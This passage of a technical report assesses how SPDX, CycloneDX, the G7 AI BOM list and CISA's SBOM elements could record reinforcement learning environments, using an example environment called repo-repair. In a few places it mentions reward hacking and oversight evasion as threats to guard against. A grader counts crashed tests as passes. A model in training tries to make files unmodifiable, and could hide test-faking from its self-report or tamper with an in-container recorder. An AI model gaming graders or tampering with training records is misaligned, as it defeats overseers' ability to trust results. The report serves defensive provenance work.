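The small number was deliberate. Early drafts tried to cover every detail of an AI system, but practitioners objected that most organisations don't keep such information. A complete record for a self-driving car could run to several gigabytes. The group therefore created a single field for known biases instead of listing every possible kind, and it postponed fields for configuration and deployment because they were hard to capture. The delay matters for repo-repair because the sandbox's memory limit can affect which attempts reach the trainer.

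Much of the information about the tasks ends up as text because of another simplification. At a conference in Japan in 2022, the group heard that tracking the history of models separately from the history of data would make SPDX harder to adopt, so it merged the two into dataCollectionProcess. This makes a record easier to write, but an investigator who wants to find every dataset written by a particular agent has to search through text.

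Feedback sometimes led the working group to add structure instead. After someone at a conference in Vancouver asked whether software could query energy use and performance metrics, the group replaced free text with structured types. Its sample record can now give a model's energy use for inference as 0.0000036 kilowatt-hours, with the number and unit in separate fields. A reward formula still has to go in a sentence. Nothing in SPDX's design prevents a structured reward field, and a request with a good example might be enough to get one considered.

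### How well the fields were tested

Rajbahadur and colleagues checked the result in four ways. They compared the fields with laws and ethical standards, and found that the fields cover 13 of the 14 pieces of information that the EU AI Act requires for registering high-risk systems, all except the parties involved in testing. They also extracted 46 requirements from eight studies of AI supply chains and could represent all of them.

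These results are weaker evidence of coverage than they appear, because project members did the matching and counted a requirement as covered even if it fit only in a general text field. The paper acknowledges that the close match with medical-device rules depends partly on such fields, which may make automation harder. By the same test, SPDX also covers repo-repair's reward formula, since a text field can hold it. Outside reviewers in two working groups broadly approved of the mapping from requirements to fields but said they would need more time to check it line by line.

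The interviews were more independent, because the ten practitioners came from outside the group and said what they would want in a record without seeing the proposed fields. The final version had a place for everything they asked for except configuration and deployment. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own professional networks, but asking people before showing them the fields was a good way to find omissions.

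A large software company then tried the fields on its own AI development between June and September 2024. The fields covered everything in its internal ethics and legal checklists, and 60% of the fields in its existing model cards. For models from other companies, software could fill in 40% of the fields from public web pages and interfaces such as Hugging Face's. The figure would probably be lower for an environment vendor, since the details of a private grader aren't public.

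None of these checks covered graders or rewards. Rajbahadur and colleagues consider the fields adequate for traditional machine learning, where a team trains a model on a fairly stable dataset. But they say SPDX urgently needs to catch up with software built on large general-purpose models, and they mention prompts and agents in particular.

### SPDX 3.1

On 26 January, SPDX (2026) announced the first release candidate for version 3.1, intended only for testing, and warned that features could still change or be removed. According to Bennet's *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, the new version adds profiles for safety, services, hardware, supply chains and operations, revises the AI and Dataset profiles, and raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76.

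The new Services profile is the most relevant to repo-repair, because in version 3.0 the judge model has to appear as a package even though nobody outside the provider has a copy. CycloneDX already has a separate way to describe services. According to SPDX, the profile covers a service's availability, where it stores data, which other providers it relies on and whether it has known vulnerabilities. A lab could use it to record which company runs the judge and where that company keeps the code it receives for scoring. A lab could also describe a live website that an environment uses in this way.

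This would help a lab manage a supplier, but it wouldn't show whether the judge scored attempts the same way in March as in February. SPDX's description of the profile doesn't mention a service's model versions or changes in its behaviour. The lab would still need a log of the judge's answers, which it could link to the service with SPDX 3.0's "hasEvidence" relationship type.

The Supply chain profile covers the organisations and people involved in a product, from sourcing to delivery, so it could record the vendor that sold a set of tasks and the subcontractors who wrote them. The Operations profile is for business information such as export-control classifications and has little to do with training. Bennet's slides and the announcement don't mention graders or rewards.

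Changes to the AI and Dataset profiles may be more useful. Rajbahadur and colleagues planned fields for an agent's identity and capabilities, links between a dataset and the prompts that generated it, and a history of fine-tuning. The first two would move much of what repo-repair now puts in dataCollectionProcess into fields that software can search. But Bennet's slides still list agentic AI as work for the second release candidate. In the accompanying talk, *What is new in SPDX 3.1*, the speaker said the first candidate was probably not completely right yet and agreed with users that the documentation was poor. The speaker also offered to consider adding fields for information that people currently have to put in comments, so environment developers could propose a reward field.

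SPDX 3.1 doesn't appear to be final. As of 9 September 2026, the SPDX news page listed the January release candidate but no finished version, so a lab that needs a stable format should use 3.0. ISO (2026) still lists version 3.0 as a draft standard, and the 2021 edition it would replace has no AI or Dataset profile.

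## Describing an environment in CycloneDX

CycloneDX is further along as a formal standard than SPDX 3. It began in the OWASP community in 2017, and the standards body Ecma International adopted it as ECMA-424 in June 2024. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) is the second edition of the standard and covers version 1.7. CycloneDX also has a more detailed way to describe a process, called a formulation, which is the best existing place to describe a training environment.

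OWASP's version history and CycloneDX's release notes give the dates of the features that matter here.

| Version | Released | Addition | Possible use for repo-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | June 2023 | Models, datasets and formulation | The training run |
| 1.6 | April 2024 | CycloneDX Attestations | Claims about hidden tests, with evidence |
| 1.7 | October 2025 | Citations | Who supplied each digest |
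| 2.0 | Expected in late 2026 | Declared and observed behaviour | What an agent could do and what it did |

### Components, services and model cards

A CycloneDX BOM lists components, each with a type, a name and usually a version and digests. A component can contain other components, and it can have a local identifier, called a bom-ref, that other entries use to refer to it. The BOM lists outside services separately. OWASP calls the document an ML-BOM if its subject is a machine learning model.

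| Part of repo-repair | CycloneDX entry | What the entry can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | Component of type "container" | Digest and the packages inside |
| Python packages | Components of type "library" | Versions and digests |
| Task data | Component of type "data" | Digest, source and sensitivity |
| Grader | Component of type "application" | Digest and source, but not its role in training |
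| Judge model | Service | Address, and the kinds of data sent to it |
| Sandbox configuration | Component of type "data" | The file's digest, with the limits as properties |

Properties are pairs of names and values that anyone can add to an entry.

The service entry suits the judge model better than SPDX 3.0's package does, and it can record that repo-repair sends source code across a trust boundary to another company. If the lab knows which model the provider runs, it can list that model as a component and state that the service depends on it.

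In CycloneDX, a model card is a structured description of a model's training, datasets, test results, intended uses and limitations. Only a component of type "machine-learning-model" may have one, so an environment's limitations have to be recorded elsewhere. For example, if the repo-repair team knows that 40 of its tasks accept some wrong fixes, it has to put the warning in a property or an annotation (a comment attached to an entry).

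The model card can describe a training dataset in a short entry inside the card, or refer to a data component that lists the dataset. The short entry has fields for a name, a web address and a classification such as "private", but none for a digest, so someone could replace the file at that address without changing the entry. A data component can have a digest, and OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* prefers referring to one for most security and compliance purposes.

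Labs often modify environments they download. CycloneDX's pedigree field can name the original component and include the changes as text, so readers of the BOM could see, for example, an edit that makes a crashed test run count as a pass. This helps when whoever made the change reports it honestly, but an attacker would leave the entry out.

### Reinforcement learning in the official guide

In OWASP's guide, published in March 2026, reinforcement learning appears mainly as one of five values of the "approach" field; the others are supervised, unsupervised, semi-supervised and self-supervised. The guide defines reinforcement learning as learning by trial and error, through interaction with an environment, to maximise rewards. However, it has no dedicated component for the environment or for whatever computes the rewards.

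The approach field takes one value, although developers usually train a language model by several methods in turn. The guide's main example is Qwen-7B, a language model from Alibaba. According to its description, Alibaba pretrained the model on web text, books and code, which fits the guide's definition of self-supervised learning, but the approach field is set to "supervised". Two free-form properties list the tuning methods as "sft" (supervised fine-tuning) and "rlhf" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A tool that searched the approach field for models trained by reinforcement learning would miss this one.

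Free-form properties are also hard to search. The property is "tune_method" in the example but "tune_methods" in the explanation below it, so a tool written from the explanation would not find the property in a record copied from the example. CycloneDX keeps a public register of property names, in which an organisation can reserve a prefix. A group of labs and vendors could agree on names for the reward weights and the grader's role without waiting for a new version of the standard. Registration is optional, however, so a vendor could keep using its own names.

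The guide also contains a mistake that validation software would accept, because every field has the right form. It gives Qwen-7B a score of 58.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. Ecma International states that the standard defines no mechanism for verifying whether a BOM is accurate or complete.

The model card's age explains some of this. According to OWASP, the card follows one of the few designs available at the time, a toolkit from TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, and Google has since archived that toolkit. OWASP plans significant improvements in later versions.

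### The training run as a formulation

A formulation describes how something was made, tested or deployed, and Ecma International lists model training among the uses of formulations. It contains one or more formulas, each of which lists the components and services the process used, along with the process's workflows. A workflow consists of tasks, and each task has steps, inputs and outputs. A workflow can also have a runtime topology, which is a graph of how components depended on each other while the workflow ran.

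The guide's example of a training workflow specifies an NVIDIA container, the PyTorch library and an H100 GPU, but it leaves ellipses for the steps, inputs and outputs, which are the fields that would describe an environment. The example also writes the formulation as a single object, whereas the standard requires a list, so a lab that copied the example exactly would produce an invalid record.

The fragment below fills in those fields for checkpoint 900, trained on repo-repair. It is an illustration and has not been validated. To save space, it leaves out some identifiers, the individual steps and the rollouts that pass from one task to the next.

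```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": { "component": {
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "bom-ref": "checkpoint-900",
    "name": "bug-fixer, step 900",
    "modelCard": { "modelParameters": {
      "approach": { "type": "reinforcement-learning" },
      "datasets": [ { "ref": "tasks" } ] } }
  } },
  "formulation": [ {
    "components": [
      { "type": "machine-learning-model", "bom-ref": "start",
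        "name": "bug-fixer, starting weights" },
      { "type": "container", "bom-ref": "image",
        "name": "repo-repair image",
        "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "3fa2..." } ] },
      { "type": "application", "bom-ref": "grader",
        "name": "repo-repair grader",
        "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "d82f..." } ] },
      { "type": "data", "bom-ref": "tasks",
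        "name": "repo-repair tasks",
        "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "60c9..." } ],
        "components": [
          { "type": "data", "bom-ref": "prompts",
            "name": "instructions and repositories" },
          { "type": "data", "bom-ref": "hidden-tests",
            "name": "hidden tests" } ] }
    ],
    "services": [
      { "bom-ref": "judge", "name": "<dated model name>" } ],
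    "workflows": [ {
      "name": "Train on repo-repair",
      "tasks": [
        { "name": "Generate rollouts",
          "inputs": [
            { "resource": { "ref": "start" } },
            { "resource": { "ref": "image" } },
            { "resource": { "ref": "prompts" } } ] },
        { "name": "Score rollouts",
          "inputs": [
            { "resource": { "ref": "grader" } },
            { "resource": { "ref": "hidden-tests" } },
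            { "resource": { "ref": "judge" } },
            { "parameters": [
              { "name": "test weight", "value": "0.8" },
              { "name": "judge weight", "value": "0.2" } ] } ] },
        { "name": "Update weights",
          "outputs": [
            { "resource": { "ref": "checkpoint-900" } } ] }
      ],
      "runtimeTopology": [
        { "ref": "grader", "dependsOn": [ "image", "judge" ] } ]
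    } ]
  } ]
}
```

Splitting the run into tasks records which inputs belong to each task, which a flat list of inputs would not. For example, the hidden tests are listed as an input to scoring but not to generating rollouts, which shows that the model was not supposed to have them. A tool could check this automatically for every environment, but it would not find a copy of the tests left in the image by mistake.

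The runtime topology can record where the grader ran. Here the grader depends on the same image as the model's sandbox, so a reader should ask whether the two shared a container. A lab that scored attempts in a fresh container could list that container as a separate component and record the grader as depending on it. SLSA provenance would look much the same whether the grader shared the sandbox's container or ran in a fresh one.

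The fragment represents a loop less well. The training program repeats the three tasks 900 times, each time with slightly different model weights, but the fragment lists each task once and gives only the starting weights as an input. Listing every repetition would take 2,700 entries. Giving each stretch between saved checkpoints its own workflow is more practical, much as a lab could treat each stretch as a separate SLSA build. If engineers changed a reward weight partway through the run, the new value would then appear in the first workflow that used it.

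Ecma International distinguishes a declared formula, which describes how to reproduce something, from an observed formula, which describes what happened. Both would be useful for repo-repair. The declared formula could specify 8 gigabytes of memory for the sandbox, and the observed one could record that half the machines had only 4. But CycloneDX's formula has no field for marking which kind it is, so the lab would have to add a property or indicate the kind in a name.

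### What a tool could look up

Suppose an investigator has a folder of these records, one per training run, and a tool that reads all the standard fields but has no built-in support for reinforcement learning.

| Question | Can the tool answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which runs used grader 91ab? | Yes, by digest |
| Which checkpoints came from runs on tasks 60c9? | Yes, by digest |
| Which runs called a particular judge? | Only if every record gives the service the same name |
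| Which component computed the reward? | No, a person has to infer it from the task's name |
| How much did the judge's score count? | Only if the tool knows the name of the parameter |
| Which grader was in use at update 400? | Only if each stretch of training has its own workflow |
| Did the judge change during the run? | No |

The first two answers cover the most urgent part of an investigation. When the repo-repair team finds the fault in grader 91ab, a search for that digest returns the runs that used it and leaves out checkpoint 900, whose run used d82f. The search tool has to follow the inputs in the formulation. A simpler tool that reads only the model card would find the tasks but not the grader.

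The search also has to use digests, because a bom-ref is unique only within one document and every record might call its grader "grader". To refer to an entry in another BOM, CycloneDX uses a BOM-Link, which identifies the other document by its serial number and version. The vendor could write one BOM for each version of repo-repair, and labs could link to it from their training records. The standard recommends, but does not require, increasing the version number when the content changes, so a lab should also store a digest of the linked document.

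Separate documents also help with secrecy. A vendor could give customers one BOM that lists the packages in the image and put the formulation, which describes how agents wrote the tasks, in a second BOM that fewer people can read.

A vendor that finds a faulty grader could use CycloneDX to warn its customers. A CycloneDX document can contain only vulnerability entries, and each lab's software could search the lab's records for the digest named in the notice, such as 91ab. The severity ratings are meant for security flaws, so the vendor would have to explain in the description that the grader counted crashes as passes.

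All this depends on software that supports the relevant fields. According to CycloneDX's *Schema Support*, the project's own Python library partially supports the specification. Before relying on a tool, a lab should load a record with a full formulation, save it and check that nothing is missing.

### Citations and attestations

A record like this usually has several contributors. The vendor supplies the digest of the tasks, the build server the digest of the image, and the training platform the list of inputs. In version 1.7, OWASP introduced citations, which identify who or what supplied a particular field. Each citation gives the field's location, the time, and either the supplier or the process that generated the value. It can also include a note, such as "copied from the vendor's website, not recomputed". An investigator who read that note would know not to treat the lab's copy of the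 digest as independent evidence.

A citation can point to a field by its position. In the fragment above, the digest of the tasks is at /formulation/0/components/3/hashes/0, counting from zero. If a tool later adds a component at the top of the list, the same path leads to the digest of the grader, and the citation wrongly attributes that digest to the vendor. CycloneDX also accepts path expressions, which can find a component by its bom-ref and are safer in records that several tools edit.

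Whoever writes the BOM can attribute a value to anyone, so a citation is only as reliable as whoever wrote it, unless the named supplier has also signed the value.

CycloneDX Attestations describe how far a product or organisation meets the requirements of a standard. They have a different purpose from in-toto attestations, despite the shared name. The writer lists the requirements, makes a claim about each, attaches evidence and states a level of confidence. Signatories can then sign the result.

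The requirements don't have to come from an official body, so a group of labs could publish a list for environments, with entries such as "the model cannot read the hidden tests during a rollout". This would avoid SCAI's problem with inconsistent wording, because every vendor would answer the same numbered requirement. Somebody would have to write the list first, because the ready-made standards that Ecma International names are OWASP's own and cover software security.

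CycloneDX also has fields for counter-claims and counter-evidence. If a vendor claims that the model cannot read the tests and attaches a scan of the sandbox, a customer could add a rollout in which the model opened one of the tests. A later customer would see both. This suits environments because faults in a grader are often discovered only after a model has exploited them. Vendors would probably be reluctant to distribute the version that includes the objections.

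### Version 2.0

Version 2.0 was close to release in September 2026. OWASP had announced an autumn release and expected Ecma International to approve the version in December. In August, Ecma International's page still listed the December 2025 edition as the standard. A lab that starts now can safely use 1.7, since OWASP says existing records will continue to work and the new features are additions.

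The most relevant addition is a way to describe AI agents' behaviour. An early CycloneDX working-group draft, from when the group hoped to include this in 1.7, calls it a Bill of Behaviors. OWASP's description of 2.0 distinguishes declared behaviour (what an agent may do, which tools it may call and where it needs human approval) from observed behaviour (what the system actually does).

This is close to what investigators need for the agent that writes repo-repair's tasks. The declaration could specify that the agent may add files to the tasks folder but needs approval to edit the grader, and the observed record could list the files it changed. No current CycloneDX field records this information as directly.

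The model in training is harder to describe. Its declared behaviour would be the list of permitted commands, and its observed behaviour could include the attempts to make files unmodifiable that *What Broke & Why* found in its logs. But OWASP describes observed behaviour as a property of a delivered system, and the model changes with every update, so a summary of what it did at step 100 may be wrong by step 900. The lab would need a record for each saved checkpoint, with the full rollout logs stored elsewhere.

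It is less clear whether 2.0 will improve the description of training itself. A CycloneDX draft of the 2.0 schema, at least a year old, divided the standard into 21 files, including one for formulation. The files for model cards and AI model parameters were empty placeholders, though the finished version may look quite different. The announcement has sections on threat models, cryptography, privacy, raw materials and licences, but none on how developers train models.

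OWASP also says that an agent can write a record of its own behaviour when it delivers its work, for a test suite or an independent assessor to check. That check would be essential in repo-repair, because a model that has learned to fake a passing test could omit this from its record. The observed behaviour should therefore come from the sandbox's logs.

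## What bills of materials leave out about reinforcement learning

SPDX and CycloneDX define the fields that a bill of materials can contain but leave most of them optional. In 2026, government cybersecurity agencies published two lists of the information a bill of materials should include, one for AI systems and one for software in general. Neither list covers reinforcement learning environments.

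### The G7 list for AI systems

In May the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published its minimum elements for an AI BOM. Agencies from Germany, Italy, France, Canada, the US, the UK and Japan wrote the list with the European Commission. The list is voluntary. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the announcement from the French agency ANSSI, presents it as a guide to what people can reasonably expect from an AI BOM.

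The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's bill of materials for AI has 50 elements in seven clusters, which cover the record itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Only one element, "model training properties", covers how developers trained a model. The group suggests filling it with a link to documentation, such as a model card, that names the training methods. Its examples include PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), two algorithms that turn rewards into weight updates.

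The algorithm's name wouldn't help much in an investigation. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group, as in the earlier example of four attempts at one repo-repair task. A lab would write "GRPO" in its documentation whether it trained with the original grader or the altered one that rewarded crashes.

The dataset elements are more useful. They cover datasets from the model's whole life cycle and include a digest, the origin of the data and, for synthetic data, the method that produced it. A lab could therefore identify repo-repair's tasks and explain that an agent wrote them. The grader has no equivalent elements. The infrastructure cluster covers software that delivers and runs the AI system, but the finished bug-fixing model runs without its grader, so the grader falls outside that cluster.

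Friedman and Leiserson (2026) criticise the list on other grounds in *Driving AI Transparency*. They argue that a voluntary list can't serve as a minimum, that some elements are too open-ended for organisations to fill in consistently, and that the agencies didn't consult broadly when they built the list. Friedman led work on SBOMs during more than ten years in the US government.

Readers can easily interpret the same element differently. Under "dataset dependency relationship", the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group asks for a list of the software used to create and maintain a dataset. OpenRegTech's *G7 SBOM for AI* (2026), a third-party, machine-readable version of the G7's elements, defines it as the relationship between a model and its datasets. The entry for repo-repair's tasks would therefore name the agent that wrote them under the G7 definition, but checkpoint 900 under OpenRegTech's.

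### The 2026 list for all software

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) followed on 29 July. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with 17 partner organisations to replace a US government list from 2021. It has 17 data fields, up from 7, and the new ones include each component's digest, the author's signature and the tool that generated the record. The list also applies to AI software, but it adds no AI-specific elements and refers readers to the G7 list for those.

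A software bill of materials works fairly well for the sale of an environment. A vendor selling repo-repair to a lab is selling a finished software product. It would list the grader and every package in the image, including the packages that other packages pulled in, and would issue a new record with each release. If a value is missing, CISA expects the vendor to state whether the value is unknown or withheld. The vendor can't know the digest of the judge model's weights, but if it withholds the grader's digest, the lab can ask why.

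However, an SBOM may leave out files that aren't code, which in repo-repair include the instructions but not the hidden tests. If someone rewrote the instruction for task 417 to ask for a harmful change, an SBOM that met every recommendation might not list the altered file.

The list also provides no test for missing components. CISA treats accuracy, coverage and completeness as out of scope, though it suggests looking for unlisted components in source repositories or with tools that analyse the finished program. TechInformed cites a 2023 study in which researchers ran six SBOM generators on 26 open-source Java projects and found that the tools could list different dependencies for the same project. The study covered only Java and particular versions of the tools, so the tools could disagree more or less on a Python environment.

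CycloneDX lets the author of an inventory label part of it as complete, incomplete or unknown, and specify whether the gaps are in the author's own components or other people's. The label is only the author's declaration. A scan of the repo-repair image could show that a "complete" label is wrong by finding an unlisted package, but it would miss tasks that the environment downloads when training starts.

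### Facts needed to trace a poisoned environment

The table below lists what investigators would want to know about a training run on repo-repair. "Typed" means the format has a standard field for the fact or, for the G7 list, a suitable element. "Free text" includes parameters and properties whose names the lab makes up.

| Fact | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.7 | G7 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment as a component | Free text (an ordinary package with a descriptive name) | Free text (an ordinary component with a descriptive name) | Absent |
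| Grader version | Typed | Typed | Absent |
| Reward formula and weights | Free text | Free text | Absent |
| Judge model and prompt | Model typed, prompt free text | Typed, with a registered property for the prompt | Absent |
| Task sampling | Free text | Free text | Absent |
| Changes during the run | Typed, if each stretch of training has its own build record | Typed, if each stretch of training has its own workflow | Absent |
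| What the model could write to | Absent | Typed for shared storage only | Absent |
| Rollouts as generated data | Typed | Typed | Typed |

A lab could include any of the missing facts in the document it links to under the G7 training element, but no element calls for them.

The typed grader version supports a search by digest, but neither format marks the component as a grader.

SPDX also limits each model to one text field about its training, according to ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*. If the lab trained its bug-fixer in 20 environments, all 20 reward formulas would have to go in that field.

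Task sampling is how the training program chooses the next task. Some programs draw every task equally often, while others skip tasks that the model always solves or always fails. If someone poisoned task 417, the model might have attempted it hundreds of times or never. Both formats can link a checkpoint to the full set of 1,000 tasks, but that link doesn't show whether the run drew task 417. Without the sampling record, the lab would have to suspect every checkpoint trained on the set.

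According to CISA, cloud software can change so often that a new SBOM for each change would overwhelm both the producer and the customer. One remedy is to take snapshots. Changes during a training run raise the same problem, and a lab could save a copy of the record with each checkpoint, along with a log of the changes since the previous checkpoint.

CycloneDX has an entry called a workspace, which describes storage shared by the tasks in a workflow and includes a write-access setting, such as read-only. A lab could use it to record that the folder with the hidden tests was read-only during rollouts. The entry isn't meant for listing permissions on individual files inside the container, where the model might replace the program that runs the tests.

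Only rollouts have a standard place in all three columns, because a lab can treat them as a dataset with a digest. They may also be the most valuable record to keep. Each rollout includes the model's actions and its reward, so a search for crashed attempts with rewards of about 0.8 could expose the altered grader even if nobody had recorded which grader was in use. But if each of 900 updates used eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, the run would produce 460,800 rollouts. The bill of materials could hold one digest for each update's batch, but the lab would still have to store the rollouts separately so that they could be searched.

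### Why the formats leave training out

The main reason is that these formats were developed to describe a finished product to the people who buy or run it. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs in order to operate. By that definition, the grader isn't a dependency of the bug-fixing model, because the model works without it. SPDX's AI profile similarly covers the "tangible outputs of the AI development process", such as packages, models and datasets.

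A bill of materials makes sense for ordinary software. When someone finds a flaw in a library, a customer needs to know whether a product contains that library, and can usually solve the problem by installing a fixed version. In reinforcement learning, a faulty grader affects a model that doesn't contain it, and fixing the grader doesn't change the model's weights. The lab has to examine its training process, rather than the contents of the product, to find out which checkpoints the fault affected, and it may have to retrain from an earlier one.

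The usual ways of acting on an SBOM also work poorly for graders. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group advises connecting AI BOMs to vulnerability scanners and security advisories, because an inventory alone gives little protection. Those tools depend on someone publishing a notice about the flaw. A grader that counts crashes as passes isn't a security vulnerability in the usual sense, and if only one vendor and a few customers have it, anyone is unlikely to publish a notice.

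This explanation covers only part of the gap, because the formats do describe some processes. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* includes model training among the uses of a formulation, and SPDX can link a model to its training data. SPDX, CycloneDX and the G7 list all have a place for datasets, even though a finished model contains neither its datasets nor its grader. Customers already have legal reasons to ask about data, such as copyright and privacy, but few have had a reason to ask about a reward formula. The formats' age probably matters too, since CycloneDX added its model card in 2023 and SPDX added its AI profile in 2024, when far fewer companies bought and sold training environments.

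No one appears to have published a proposal for a bill of materials specific to reinforcement learning environments. The closest proposal is Tan and colleagues' attestation for training runs.

### Custom properties or a shared profile

A lab could reasonably decide that it doesn't need a new format, because an environment is software plus data and both standards already describe those. CISA makes a similar argument about AI in general, saying that because AI is software, the general list already covers many of its components. The repo-repair team can put the digests of its image, grader and tasks in standard fields today, and the reward weights in custom properties. This takes little work and doesn't depend on a standards committee. It also supports the most urgent search, finding every run that used grader 91ab, because that search needs only a digest.

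A long list of extra fields for environments could produce records full of blanks because, as practitioners told the SPDX working group, most organisations don't keep very detailed information.

Records become hard to search when they come from several organisations. Suppose a lab trains on environments from three vendors and learns that one judge model gives high scores to any code with a flattering comment at the top. The lab wants to find every environment where that judge counted for more than 10% of the reward. One vendor's record has a "judge weight" property with the value 0.2. Another's has "test_coef" with the value 0.8, so the reader has to work out the judge's share. The third describes the reward formula in a sentence. All three records are valid, but a search for "judge weight" finds only the first.

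CycloneDX's *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* reserves property names for AI models, including parameter count and vocabulary size, but none for an environment or a reward. A lab can add its own name after the prefix "_undefined", but the value and its meaning are then arbitrary. The taxonomy's suggested tuning methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback but not reinforcement learning with an automatic grader, which repo-repair uses. The taxonomy allows similar values, so each lab could invent its own term for that method too.

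Even registered names can be inconsistent. The register defines the property "tune_method", but its own example uses "tuning_method", the same kind of error as in OWASP's guide.

Friedman and Leiserson argue for an agreed list of facts, expressible in both SPDX and CycloneDX, to connect policy goals with file formats. They want model developers, cloud providers, customers and researchers to draw it up together, as happened with the original SBOM list. Each fact should be easy for suppliers to obtain, useful for responding to supply-chain threats, and recorded in the same way by different organisations. Their starting list covers models and datasets but not graders or rewards.

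Those criteria would favour a short profile for environments. The grader's digest and role, the reward weights, and the judge's name and prompt all meet them, because the lab needs this information to run the training and most of it fits in a number or a digest. Task sampling would be useful to record but hard to standardise, because labs use different methods and may change them during a run. A digest of the sampling code and its settings might be enough. Full rollouts are too large to include, so the profile could require only their digests and location.

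For a lab that builds all its own environments, custom properties are probably enough, because the lab can choose the names and enforce them. But vendors already sell the same environments to several labs, which makes a shared profile worthwhile. Neither standard would have to change, because vendors could register the names with CycloneDX and define a matching SPDX extension. They should also publish a complete sample record and a program that rejects misspelt names, since existing examples contain mistakes.

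A profile would still describe components rather than behaviour. Friedman and Leiserson point out that an AI BOM can't fully capture what a system is doing at a particular moment, especially if the system uses outside services, as repo-repair does for its judge.

### Adoption and disclosure

Practical use of AI BOMs is at an early stage, according to Friedman and Leiserson. Several companies sell tools for producing them, and at least two open-source projects also provide such tools. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to use AI BOMs internally. This suggests some demand, but a contractor's claim about its internal practice is weak evidence of what the records contain.

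Ordinary SBOMs are more developed and have more legal support. According to CISA, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. TechInformed reports that a January 2026 US memorandum allows federal agencies to write contracts that require an SBOM on request, but doesn't oblige them to. Friedman and Leiserson note that the EU AI Act requires technical documentation of training methods, datasets and data provenance for some systems, though not in the form of an AI BOM.

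Software support is growing. On 5 October, SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) reported four new tools in five weeks. A week later it added Pitloom, which generates SPDX 3 records for Python applications and AI models by reading Python build settings and model files. This saves people from filling in fields by hand, but a file of weights doesn't normally identify the grader used in training. A tool that reads only the finished model can't recover it, so the lab has to record it during the run.

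Many companies also don't want to publish such records. According to Friedman and Leiserson, developers of many of the largest commercial models treat training data and lineage (the earlier models and data behind a model) as trade secrets, so this information is often missing for the models people use most. Graders are probably at least as sensitive, because a competitor could use a published grader to train its own model, and publishing a grader's hidden tests would let anyone see them.

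Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields in the standard and have suppliers mark missing values. They also propose that contracts require suppliers to keep an inventory and use it to answer customers' questions, without handing it over. If a vendor announced the fault in grader 91ab, a customer could ask a lab whether any of its models had trained with that grader, and the lab could answer without revealing how the grader works. The customer would have to trust the answer, though contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certification would give the lab some reason to be honest.

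This arrangement suits training environments because the people who most need the record work inside the lab. It could also start sooner than a requirement to hand over an AI BOM. Friedman and Leiserson's draft legislation would give officials 540 days to settle the list of elements and another 180 to write it into contract rules, almost two years in all.

As drafted, though, the inventory clause would not cover repo-repair's grader. The clause applies to components "incorporated into or configured as part of" the AI system, and the grader is neither. Adding "or used to train" would include the grader.

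## Tools that generate signed bills of materials during training

A finished model contains no record of its grader, so the lab has to record the grader during the run. Anyone who fills in the bill of materials afterwards must rely on notes and memory, and could leave out an embarrassing dataset without anyone noticing. Several research groups have built tools that collect the information automatically, and most of these tools also sign it. The tools differ mainly in where the recording software runs and whom a reader has to trust.

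### Recording from outside the job or inside it

In *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026), the training platform records how a model was trained, so that nobody has to rely on the developers' account. A developer submits a model, a dataset and settings such as the number of epochs (passes through the data), but can't log in to the machines or run other code on them. A worker machine downloads the files and trains the model in a container. It then computes SHA-256 digests of the inputs, the trained model, the metrics and the logs, and lists them in an in-toto link. It also writes a CycloneDX record of the settings and the container, and signs both documents with the platform's key. Anyone can upload the record, or a single file, to check that the digests match.

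Recording took about 0.4 seconds on a machine with a consumer graphics card, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231. The time hardly changes because the worker does the hashing after training ends. The result is therefore weak evidence about a run that receives new inputs throughout.

There is less evidence on tampering. Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detects modified files, as expected from digests, but they discuss the threats by type and don't say how many attacks they tried. They acknowledge that a poisoned dataset in a valid format would pass, and that code escaping its container could compromise the process.

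AIBoMGen supports only classification and regression with TensorFlow. It deliberately prevents users from running arbitrary code on the workers, because they could use it to falsify the record. Training on repo-repair would need custom code and would also run code that the model writes, so the platform would have to relax this restriction, on which its guarantees depend.

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes aibom-toolkit, software that records a job from inside the job's container. It is designed for secure facilities where researchers analyse sensitive data such as health records. Small Python programs list the installed packages before the job starts, intercept imports and model loading while it runs, and hash the results afterwards. A Merkle tree links the results to a signed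 record in an extended version of CycloneDX 1.5.

This design can record a library that the job loads partway through, which a list made at the start would miss. But the recorder runs in the same container as the job. If repo-repair's hidden tests also ran there, the model's code might be able to stop the recorder or edit its output before it is signed.

The main test workload was a cancer-outcome prediction model built with XGBoost, a decision-tree library. The paper's three headline figures each measure something narrower than the accuracy of a training record.

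| Reported result | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| 98.7% reproducibility | How closely software rebuilt from the records in four separate facilities matched the original, by digest |
| 96.2% precision | How often a reported vulnerability match was correct, across 17 workflows |
| 63% less manual work | Analysts' time per check, which fell from 110 minutes to 41 |

These figures don't measure whether a record would reveal false claims about the training data. The paper reports timings only for checking records, so the slowdown to a training job is unknown. The sample record also gives the model the type "ai-model", which CycloneDX doesn't allow. The paper's checking program accepts it because it tests only that the type is text.

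Radanliev and colleagues suggest that when the recorder can't identify a component, it should flag that component as unverifiable and mark the whole record as partly attested. This is worth copying, and a lab could do it for repo-repair's judge model, whose weights it can't hash.

### Fields that need a written description

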